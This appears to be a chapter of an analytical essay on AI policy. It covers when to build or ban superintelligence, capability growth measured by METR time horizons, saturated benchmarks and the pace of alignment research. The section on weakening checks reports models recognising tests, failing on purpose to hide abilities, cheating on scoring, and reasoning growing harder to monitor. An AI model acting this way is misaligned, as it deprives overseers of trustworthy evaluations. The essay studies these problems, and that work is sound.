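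Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher's model assumes what they call independent learning, meaning that information arrives with time whether or not anybody builds. This is plausible for a valley, which biologists can study for as long as it stays dry, but less obviously true of AI. If people could find out whether a superintelligence is safe only by building one, a contingent gap would stay open for as long as they refrained. Researchers do learn from weaker systems, so the truth is probably somewhere in between, and the value of waiting again depends on the unsettled question of how well those lessons carry over to stronger systems.

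### Two invented cases

A hypothetical example shows when the kind of limit matters. Suppose a safe superintelligence is worth 100, an unsafe one is worth -1,000, and never building one is worth 0. If the limit is contingent, the developer can wait to learn whether the system is safe and build it only if it is. A safe system is then worth 90 instead of 100 because the benefits arrive later. If the limit is permanent, waiting reveals nothing about whether the system is safe.

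If there is a 20 per cent risk that the system is unsafe, building now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. Waiting under a contingent limit is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72, since the developer builds only if the system proves safe. At a 5 per cent risk, building now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, and waiting is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5.

| Risk | Build now | Wait for the truth | Never build | Best choice if the limit is contingent | Best choice if the limit is permanent |
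|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −120 | 72 | 0 | Wait | Never build |
| 5% | 45 | 85.5 | 0 | Wait | Build now |

At 20 per cent, nobody should build today under either kind of limit. The kind of limit affects only what to do next, because research that would reveal the truth is worth up to 72 under a contingent limit and nothing under a permanent one. At 5 per cent, the kind of limit changes today's choice. A developer should wait if it expects to learn the truth, but build now if it is sure that nobody ever will.

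With these payoffs, building now beats never building whenever the risk is below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. Building now beats waiting to find out whether the system is safe only when the risk is below 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent. So the kind of limit changes today's choice only when the risk is between about 1 and 9 per cent. If the loss from an unsafe system is 10,000 instead of 1,000, that range moves down to between roughly 0.1 and 1 per cent. A bigger loss always lowers the range, but only an infinite loss removes it. People who forbid unverified building at any level of risk are in effect assuming an infinite loss.

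People seldom know which kind of limit they face, but at a 5 per cent risk they do not need to be sure. The expected loss from waiting is 9.5, a 95 per cent chance of losing 10. If the developer learns by waiting whether the AI is safe, they avoid an expected loss of 50, a 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000. If they learn nothing, they can still build without verification, a little late. Waiting is therefore better if the chance of learning the truth is above 9.5 ÷ 50, or 19 per cent. Someone who is 75 per cent confident that verification is impossible should still wait, because that leaves a 25 per cent chance that it is possible.

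Both cases make waiting look more valuable than it would be in practice. In both, the delay settles the question completely, and a single decision-maker controls whether anyone builds the system. A real test would leave some doubt, and if a rival launches the same system during the delay, the developer who waited still faces the risk.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

In those cases we learn the truth all at once. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) instead models a risk that falls gradually. He compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Everyone now alive will eventually die, he argues, and a superintelligence that went well might cure ageing, so waiting until it is safer to build one would also lead to deaths.

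In his simplest timing model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. A successful launch raises this to 1,400 years, roughly how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever. A failed launch kills everyone, and the probability of failure falls by a constant fraction each year as safety research advances. The model includes only the interests of people who already exist.

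The best time to launch follows from comparing what one more year of waiting gains and costs. Let P be the probability that a launch today would fail, and let k be the continuous rate at which P is falling. (If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, k = −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10 per cent a year gives a k of about 0.105.)

- By waiting, a person gains one more year of ordinary life. The launch also becomes safer, which adds 1,400 × k × P expected years.
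- The person also runs a 1 in 40 chance of dying before the launch, and so of losing the 1,400 × (1 − P) years that a launch today would be worth on average. The expected cost is 35 × (1 − P) years.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger. The two are equal when 1 + 1400kP = 35(1 − P), which gives the level of risk at which to launch:

P* = 34 / (35 + 1400k)

This threshold follows from Bostrom's assumptions. His appendix gives a more general version, which reduces to this one if people neither discount the future nor expect life to be better after a launch than it is now. If the limit is permanent and research will never reduce the risk, k is 0 and P* is 34/35, so in this model people should launch at once at any risk up to about 97 per cent. If research reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year, P* is about 19 per cent. The faster research reduces the risk, the less risk people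 should accept today, because they give up more by not waiting.

Few people value a distant year of life as much as next year, so Bostrom also discounts future years of life by 3 per cent annually. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 years today, the 40 years about 18, and the threshold becomes 34 / (77 + 1400k). The launch dates below are Bostrom's. The thresholds, and the gain from launching on the best date instead of never, follow from his formulas.

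| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk is at or below | Best launch date if risk starts at 20% | Best launch date if risk starts at 50% | Gain over never launching, if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | At once | Never | None |
| 0.1% | 43% | At once | In 142.3 years | Less than an hour |
| 1% | 37% | At once | In 29.1 years | About 5 months |
| 10% | 15% | In 2.6 years | In 11.3 years | About 5 years |

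If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the kind of limit reverses today's choice, as it did in the invented case with a 5 per cent risk. People should launch at once if research will achieve nothing, but wait 2.6 years if it cuts the risk by a tenth each year. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, nobody should launch today at any of these speeds of research, but the speed still changes the plan, which ranges from never launching to launching in 11 years.

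The bottom three rows for a 50 per cent risk all describe contingent limits, but they differ greatly in their value to people now alive. If risk falls by 0.1 per cent a year, the launch comes after 142 years, and only about 3 per cent of today's population would live to see it. Averaged over that whole population, the discounted benefit is less than an hour of life per person, so for them the gap is practically permanent. If risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the benefit is about five years of discounted life per person. The speed of research therefore matters far more to them than whether success is provably impossible.

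When nothing more can be learned, the only options are to launch now or never, and a modest change in what people value can switch the model's recommendation from one to the other. At a constant risk of 50 per cent, the model recommends never launching if people discount at 3 per cent. It recommends launching at once if they do not discount, or if they discount at 3 per cent but expect life after a successful launch to be twice as good as it is now. The finding that better research prospects lower the acceptable risk holds in all three versions.

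The impossibility results about certainty also don't put a technology in the top row. Bostrom uses one rate for progress in both making a system safer and finding out whether it is safe, and either can advance even if perfect certainty is impossible. In the model, a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year never reaches zero, and people launch when it is still 15 per cent, a level at which few would call the system verified. To put a real technology in the top row, one would have to show that no research will reduce the risk at all, which is a much stronger claim than any of the theorems supports. Bostrom also has a more elaborate version of the model in which safety research speeds up once the system exists.

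### Whose waiting counts

Bostrom calls his approach person-affecting, meaning that it considers only people who already exist. An impersonal approach would also count future generations, who may never exist if a launch goes wrong. In the preamble to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had planned an impersonal analysis too, but left it out because the text was already long, and that he might never return to it. He warns that judging which timeline is best all things considered would require including important factors he does not cover. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. In the discussion below the text, he says he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be one component of a more plausible view.

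Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the model counts existing people's remaining years but leaves out much else that they want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Another commenter pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality.

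A defender of the approach replied that people show little concern for the distant future in how they save, vote and have children. Bostrom made a similar point about governments, which spend far more on their present citizens than on preventing climate change or managing nuclear waste. These are fair descriptions of how people behave, but they don't justify giving future people zero weight. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction, which is what zero weight implies, apart from the harm to people already alive.

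One reader tested how much this matters by changing the undiscounted model so that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's purely self-interested person launches after eight months, when the risk is about 19 per cent, and can expect 1,120 more years. The slightly generous person launches after 11 years, when the risk is about 6 per cent, and can still expect 1,008. The same generosity delayed the launch by at least four years across all the combinations of risk and research speed in Bostrom's table. But the reader noted, for a version with a larger sacrifice, that waiting achieves nothing if safety research makes no progress.

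Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. In that case, a deal that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and gave the rest 1,400 years of life would be as good, by the model's measure, as a launch with a 97 per cent risk of extinction, which the model favours. The commenter expected almost everyone to find the deal horrible. Bostrom answered that his simplest model shows only the effect on average life expectancy, ignores how gains and losses are distributed, and was never meant to show what is acceptable. That answer is sound, but it limits how much the model can contribute to a decision about a ban.

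Counting future generations changes what "practically permanent" means. In earlier work from 2003, Bostrom concluded that, from an impersonal perspective, even a very long delay can be best if it makes extinction less likely. A gap that takes 142 years to close is practically permanent for nearly everyone alive today, but it is short compared with a future that could last millions of years.

Medicine could also make waiting less risky for people now alive. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 per cent within five years, without superintelligence. They could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with less risk of dying than they would face in a ten-year wait today. Most of them would outlive some gaps that are now practically permanent for them.

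### Conditions for lifting a ban

People who want to ban the development of superintelligence have to decide whether the ban should ever end, and so whether its text should distinguish a temporary limit on verifying safety from a permanent one. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. It had 71,390 signatures by late July 2026.

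The wording leaves open whether verification will ever become possible. Under it, nobody should lift the ban before the conditions hold, but the ban need not end once they do. The phrase "will be done" also means that a working method is not enough, because scientists would have to be confident that whoever builds the system will use the method properly.

The signatories quoted in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), do not all have the same limit in mind. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio treats the limit as contingent when he says that scientists must work out how to design systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people. The actor Stephen Fry regards superintelligence as, by definition, a power that people could neither understand nor control, which would be an in-principle limit.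 They can sign the same text because they agree about what to do now. If researchers announced a convincing method of verification, Bengio would have a reason to support lifting the ban, but Fry would not if he meant "by definition" literally.

Stuart Russell, another AI researcher who signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That description fits Bengio's position better than Fry's. Public opinion also appears conditional. In the institute's own poll of Americans, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Many of them might therefore accept it if scientists agreed, though the poll did not measure how many.

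Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an illustrative text on their book's website. Article XV gives the treaty unlimited duration. A state may withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but during those months it must help the treaty's international agency certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. A state therefore cannot withdraw to build a superintelligence, even if it believes it has solved the safety problem.

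Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after what is presumably a very long delay, and that they suggest creating genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the transition. If he is right, they consider the limit contingent rather than permanent, even though the treaty they propose has no end date. These positions are compatible because a treaty without an end date lasts until its parties change or end it, and drafters who have no idea when the science will be ready can't set a sensible date.

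MIRI's own proposal has a clearer end point. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people have developed and put in place proper ways to reduce the danger. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists procedures for amending the agreement and for orderly withdrawal, so states could loosen the rules as verification improves without abandoning them.

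Drafters could instead set a fixed term and create a body at the start to work out the conditions for resuming development. This would guarantee a review, but a fixed term is safe only if the gap closes before the term ends or the parties renew the ban. If the limit is permanent, they will face the same choice when the term ends, with no better evidence.

### Whether a condition that nobody can meet is a permanent ban

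An obvious objection to the Statement on Superintelligence is that its conditions sound reasonable but could never be met, so it amounts to a permanent ban. Bostrom raises a related worry about pauses in general, that a brief moratorium could become what he calls a "de facto permaban", or that governments could keep extending it without ever formally making it permanent.

A ban that depends on a condition nobody can meet will never end. But the ban in the statement depends on a scientific consensus, and scientists often reach one without certainty. The theorems that rule out a general and infallible safety checker therefore do not make that condition impossible to meet, unless scientists refuse to endorse any system without a guarantee, as Yampolskiy would.

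The condition could still go unmet for less fundamental reasons. The statement does not specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, which fields they should come from, or who decides that they have reached one. Scientists could keep disagreeing long after the evidence was good enough for most purposes. Bostrom sees the same difficulty with regulation that would permit development once it met set safety standards. He thinks such regulation might in theory be better than an outright ban, but that sensible criteria could be hard to specify precisely enough.

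Vague criteria also make it easier to procrastinate. Bostrom compares the decision to getting into cold water, where a swimmer who resolves to go in may think "not today" each time the moment comes. Delay could also continue without weakness of will, because if the people in charge are usually neither very old nor very ill, they have a personal interest in waiting a few more decades, and so will their successors. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless delay in most circumstances, but he is more concerned about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

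Bostrom's model does not lead to endless postponement, although one commenter thought that rerunning it each year would always give the same recommended delay. The risk falls each year while the threshold stays the same, so a recommended wait of three years becomes two after the first year and one after the second. Committing to a threshold in advance protects against endless postponement in a way that case-by-case judgement does not. The Statement on Superintelligence has no such threshold, which is understandable in a one-sentence text but would be a serious omission from a law.

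Even if the conditions proved impossible to meet, the ban could still be the best policy. In the invented case with a 20 per cent risk, a permanent ban is best if no one can ever find out whether building is safe, because the ban is worth 0 and building is worth −120. With a 5 per cent risk, building is worth 45, so the same ban is the worse choice. The objection therefore matters only to people who think the risk is low enough to justify building without verification. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are close to certain that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, could accept that their treaty might last for ever and still support it.

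A conditional ban and a permanent one can look identical for decades, since both forbid the same systems, but only under a conditional ban does research into verifying a superintelligence affect whether anyone may build one. That research is the only way to meet the condition, so a government that is serious about the condition should fund the research and say what kind of result would count. If the government funds no such research, it keeps the yearly fall in risk close to zero, and the ban will be permanent for the people living under it even though it is written as conditional.

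## How fast capabilities grow and how soon tests are outgrown

Premise 2 is that adequate verification will not exist by the deadline, and the deadline depends partly on how fast capabilities grow. In the worked example, capabilities rose by 15 units a year on an invented scale. Nobody has such a scale for real systems, but two measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, cover enough years to show a trend.

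### What a time horizon measures

Most benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, have a short useful life. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, models soon ace a benchmark, and their scores on it aren't comparable with scores on its harder successor. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed a common unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human rather than model working time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

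METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates.
2. An AI agent, a model equipped with tools, attempts every task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success for each task length.
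4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

If h is the horizon and t is the time a person needs, one can write the curve as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

where b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives two points on one such curve: 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. That makes b about 0.58, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. If the curve held at higher reliability, the 95 per cent horizon would be about two minutes.

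The AI researcher Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that people read too much into the headline figures, because a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar and a graph built on it does not show whether systems are reliable. This is a good objection to forecasts that AI will soon replace software engineers. It matters less for judging danger, because a system that could break into a secure network on half its attempts would already be a serious threat, especially if it could try again.

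### Why the doubling times differ

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates: 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The most recent figure, from November 2026, is second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

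Published doubling times range from 89 days to about seven months. The last column below shows how long it would take at each rate to get from a 40-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one, roughly from a work week to a work year.

| Period or reading | Doubling time | Growth per year | From a work week to a work year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (about 7 months) | 3.6-fold | 3.0 years |
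| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 7-fold | 2.0 years |
| Since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 10-fold | 1.7 years |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.4 years |
| Readings from spring 2026 | About 4 months | 8-fold | 1.9 years |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 1.7 years |

Most of the spread comes from the choice of starting year, since growth sped up around 2024. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228 and re-estimated 14 models. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57 and 35 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. Lower early values and higher later ones make the trend line steeper, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. The estimate since 2024 also fell, from 109 days to 89.

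The 89-day doubling time is the least certain estimate. It covers the shortest period, and METR gives no confidence interval for it, though it gives one of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated some recent values by up to a fifth. The correction would lengthen the doubling time slightly. Four months is a more cautious estimate of the doubling time since 2024.

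*METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January figures, forecast that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' spending on computation. The November reading shows no slowdown yet.

The choice among the growth rates in the table changes the schedule by a year or two. Even at the slowest rate, the horizon would grow from a work week to a work year in three years. But nobody knows what horizon, if any, corresponds to the critical level at which a system could do irreversible harm, so these dates are not forecasts of the deadline.

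### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a check

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. Like the time horizon, the index began rising faster in early 2024, but by Epoch's figures the rate has been steady since then.

A steady rise on this index is compatible with exponential growth in the time horizon. Naam reports a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80 per cent success. At 14 to 16 points a year, the horizon would double roughly every four months. The two measures therefore agree, but they are not fully independent, since both rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers. Neither much supports the claim that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

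The main evidence for such a claim comes from inside Anthropic, which keeps its own version of the index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If the whole industry sustained that pace, the doubling time would fall to roughly two months.

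This result warrants caution. The estimate includes unreleased models, and Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace has not changed, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to the company catching up with its rivals. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

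Premise 2 does not require acceleration, since steady exponential growth may already be too fast for verification. But acceleration would make the problem worse because, as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, each faster cycle leaves less time to verify a model before it helps build the next one.

### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than the work in most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that a computer can score all of them, that none involves working with or against other agents, and that mistakes in them seldom have lasting consequences. He also thinks METR timed too few people and that they were unrepresentative. METR acknowledges many of these limits. It says its human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project, and it has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

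Test tasks can differ greatly from real ones. Naam estimates from the companies' own data that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from the index are 33 and 41 times as long.

A gap of that size could delay the deadline without removing it. If real work lagged by a constant factor of 33, the delay would be about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace. But Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than forecast from METR's chart.

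OpenAI's figures look different at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October 2026, the unaided success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, which suggests that the horizon at that success rate more than doubled in seven months. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the mix of tasks may have changed. They still suggest that Naam is right about how far performance on real work trails performance on the benchmark, but that the horizon on real work has grown fast at moderate success rates.

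### Tests that run out of hard problems

To measure a model's ability, a test needs some problems the model solves and some it fails. Once the model solves nearly all the problems, its score gives only a lower bound on its ability, and researchers call the benchmark saturated.

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026, 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. Epoch declared the tier saturated after the model had also solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected errors and reduced the set from 50 problems to 43, but these changes cannot explain a rise of more than 90 points.

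METR's enlarged task set lasted an even shorter time. In January 2026 METR more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, but already noted that the latest models failed relatively few of its tasks. On 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November, more than six months later. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would have roughly tripled in that time.

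Estimates become very imprecise near the upper limit of a test. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Cheating, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, also makes estimates uncertain. METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. This 24-fold difference equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate.

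Adding longer tasks would help, but someone has to determine how long people take to complete them. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Measuring the human time for a year-long task would take at least a year, however many people researchers hired, and at the recent rate the horizon would double three times in that year. Estimates avoid the delay, but they make the scale less trustworthy for the longest tasks, where accuracy matters most.

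Some tests have no fixed upper limit. METR has devised one that compares what an AI and human researchers each spend to achieve the same improvement. The score is the budget below which the AI is cheaper. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test's first use, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Six models, each allowed to spend up to $10,000 per run, had estimated scores between $0 and $3,300. A stronger model would score higher, at least until training could not be made any faster. Saturation therefore depends partly on how people design tests, though this contest covers only a small part of what a dangerous system might do.

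### Checks that weaken as systems improve

More capable systems can also make existing checks less informative. One reason is that a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Test environments often contain clues, such as invented company names or convenient files, and spotting them takes the same inference skills that make a model useful. A model that spots these clues may behave better than it would in real use, or hide an ability by failing on purpose. Researchers can make tests more realistic, but the better a model is at noticing what is fake, the more realistic the tests must be.

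This already affects how people assess safety reports. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work. According to PulseAugur, one of METR's concerns was that evaluation awareness could weaken the alignment assessment. Developers can still reduce evaluation awareness as models become more capable. Leike reported that Anthropic did so in Claude Opus 4.5 by removing some training data.

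Another check is to read the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer or act. A person or a second AI system can search those steps for signs of trouble, as METR did when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. This works only while the model puts the relevant reasoning into words that a reader can follow.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. Monitors can still review what an agent does. In experiments that METR (2026) described in its February progress report, one model reviewed the actions of another that was working on a software task and sometimes pursued a second task. How accurately the monitor detected the second task, however, varied with the relative strength of the two models. A monitor that is good enough for this year's agents may therefore be too weak for next year's.

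In the worked example, the verification frontier rose by 5 units a year regardless of what developers built. If methods that worked on older systems fail on new ones, researchers will have to replace those methods before making further progress. Developers may be able to prevent some of this by training models to keep their reasoning readable, so the loss may not be permanent.

### What a saturated test implies about safety

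FrontierMath measures whether a model can solve difficult problems, while a test for deception measures what the model tends to do. A model could be completely honest or lie constantly, whatever its FrontierMath score. The saturation of Tier 4 therefore doesn't show that nobody can verify GPT-6 Astra's safety.

Some safety cases rely directly on capability tests. A developer may argue that a model is safe because it cannot do a certain kind of harm, whatever its aims. To support that claim, the developer needs a test that the model fails. Once the model passes, the test no longer supports this argument, even if the model is harmless, and the developer needs another way to show that it is safe.

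The substitute may be much weaker. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risks from automated AI research were low, relying partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It found the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because METR had earlier shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

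The loss also matters to anyone who plans to release a system and fix its failures later, because a test that gives only a lower bound cannot show that the system is below the critical level. In the worked example, a saturated test might show that a system is at 40 or above, but not whether it is at 45 or 50.

Marcus is right that METR's earlier task set could still measure progress at 80 per cent success, but that gives little support to a claim that a model cannot do something harmful, since a system that succeeds half the time is able to do it. Harder kinds of work offer better support for now. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. A developer could still use that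 failure as evidence that its model cannot do a harmful task on its own, if the developer could show that the task requires the same kind of judgement.

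## Estimates of how fast alignment science advances

Premise 2 depends as much on the pace of alignment science as on the growth of capabilities. Analysts can plot capability growth, though they disagree about its rate. Nobody has managed to do this for alignment science. In the worked example, the verification frontier rose by 5 units a year, but that figure was invented, and no measured rate exists to replace it.

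### The missing unit

The economist Li Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard, meaning the chance per month of a catastrophe. Such a measure would help developers estimate how much research time they need before launching a system. For example, if a year of research reliably halved the hazard, cutting it to a sixteenth would take four years. Gan needs such a figure for a model of how regulators could pace AI development, and has to base it on other people's judgements.

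Hazard is hard to measure because the catastrophe has not happened. Papers, researchers and grants are easier to count, but a field can publish twice as many papers without getting closer to its goal.

Another obstacle is that researchers cannot test an alignment plan on the kind of system they designed it for, which is also the problem behind the dispute about the first critical try. One online essay contrasts this with astronomy. Astronomers found that Mercury strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Some proposed an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, to explain this, but nobody ever found it, and the mismatch remained until Einstein replaced the theory. Alignment researchers have no superintelligence to check their theories against, so they use today's models or theoretical ones as stand-ins. The essay concludes that the opinions of colleagues therefore decide what counts as good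 work.

That claim is fair for superintelligence but too strong for intermediate systems. Each new generation of models lets researchers test whether methods that worked on the previous one still work. If they wrote down their predictions before every release and scored them afterwards, they would gather evidence about how much carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones, which neither side of that dispute has been able to estimate. The essay similarly recommends increasing capability in smaller steps, so that what researchers learn from one system only has to carry over to a slightly stronger one.

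### Research that more people cannot speed up

In 2022 Nate Soares proposed a toy model of how long alignment might take. In the model, aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes 1,000 person-years of research. AGI here means AI that can do roughly what people can do across most kinds of mental work. Of the 1,000 person-years, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, in which every step has to wait for the one before. The chains need serial research time, which is calendar time that adding more people can't shorten.

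The model implies the following completion times, if every researcher is capable of the work and someone always attends to the four chains:

| Capable researchers | Years to finish |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 25 |
| 400 | 25 |

Up to 40 people, doubling the field halves the time. After that, extra people make no difference.

Soares used the model to argue against colleagues who defended work that advances capabilities by saying it advances alignment even more. If AGI is 26 years away, the field finishes its alignment research with a year to spare. If the colleagues' work brings AGI two years closer, the field falls a year short, even if that work completes all 900 years of the research that people can do in parallel.

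Soares thinks that studying the behaviour of existing systems is the easiest work to divide up, since many people can make observations at once. Enough researchers might even come to understand how one particular artificial mind thinks. Finding the right concepts for describing minds at all has to happen more in sequence. He doubts that anyone could have rushed general relativity, and notes that technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas until a younger generation, which learned those ideas but is less attached to them, finds better ones. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years will not be enough, however famous the problem becomes. He considers even the 25 years in his model optimistic.

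In 2023 he added that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in a quarter of the time, because a talented newcomer usually starts a new research direction instead of speeding up an existing one. If he is right, even the 900 shareable years would take longer than the table shows.

His examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics. An obvious objection is that engineering is easier to divide among many people, as the speed of wartime technological progress shows. A defender of the model replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Once somebody does, many engineers could work on it in parallel.

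The history of quantum physics, a field that Soares mentions, supports both of them. Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900, and physicists had no consistent theory of it until Werner Heisenberg's work in 1925. Within a few years, many people were applying the theory to atoms, molecules and metals.

Another reader questioned whether safety requires a full theory. Rough, practical alignment methods might be good enough for systems of about human ability, and people could then improve those methods before building anything stronger. Similarly, a developer who has to verify that a serious accident is less likely than some stated figure may not need a complete science of minds, although that depends on how low the figure is and how capable the system is.

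Soares's conclusion depends almost entirely on the 25-year figure, which he made up for the illustration. If the same 100 person-years formed 20 chains of five years each, a field of 200 people could finish everything in five years. The model explains why the longest chain can matter more than the size of the field, but nobody has measured that chain's length.

### What researchers in the field expect

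Alignment researchers might have a sense of how fast their field is advancing. In 2024 the technology company AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers and members of the effective altruism (EA) movement. The company recruited them through posts on two online forums and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response, according to its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. About 125 alignment researchers took part. Most were under 30, and only about 40 per cent had been in the field for two years or more.

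The survey asked respondents whether they agreed that current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives, and the most common answer on a five-point scale was "somewhat disagree". More than 60 per cent supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. Most did not expect AGI within five years, so they were not simply reacting to a very short deadline. However, they were more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they guessed their colleagues would be.

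These answers don't translate into a rate of progress, because whether alignment is "on track" depends on both the speed of alignment research and the arrival date of AGI. Someone who expects alignment to take 30 years and AGI to take 40 would agree with the statement. Someone who expects alignment to take five years and AGI to take three would disagree, despite thinking that alignment is advancing much faster. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what solving alignment means.

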